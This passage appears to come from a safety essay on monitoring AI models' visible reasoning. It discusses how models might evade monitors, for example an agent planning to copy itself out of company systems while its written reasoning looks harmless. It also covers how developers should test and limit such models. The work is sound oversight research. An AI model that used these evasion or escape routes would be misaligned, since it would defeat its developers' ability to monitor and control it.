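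How much of this a model must withstand depends on how the developer uses the monitor. If the monitor has to stop dangerous behaviour after release, the roadmap says no prompt should enable the model to evade it, because a widely used model will eventually read about methods of evasion, including in safety papers. If the developer uses the monitor only to look for bad tendencies before release, the test can be less severe, because the developer can control what the model reads. Either way, the developer has to estimate whether ordinary training put the model under as much pressure to evade the monitor as the reinforcement learning did, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to do this.

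A monitor can also fail when the model needs to reason in text but doesn't need to write anything incriminating. An agent planning to copy itself out of a company's systems might write down server names and transfer speeds, as an honest engineer would, without stating its purpose. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden. The tests should therefore include dangerous tasks that a model can break into innocent-looking steps.

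The limited rule has practical problems of its own. Someone has to decide which tasks are dangerous, and an agent can reach a dangerous result through a series of minor tasks. Developers also choose a model's architecture and training before they know all the ways customers will use it, so they can't make only its dangerous reasoning readable. They could offer an opaque model for subtitles and quizzes and a readable one for security work, but they would have to stop customers from using the opaque model for dangerous tasks.

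Even with these problems, the findings support the limited rule much better than the blanket one. The best evidence that text is informative comes from tasks on which a model has to use it, while tasks that don't require the text provide the best evidence that it can be empty or misleading.

The limited rule will cover fewer dangerous tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. When a model can do a dangerous task using only its internal states, as it already can with the irreversible payment, the first part of the safety case fails, and readable text on that task no longer shows that the model is safe. For such tasks, the developer has to limit what the model can do, require a person's approval, find another kind of monitor that passes the same tests, or keep the model away from the task.
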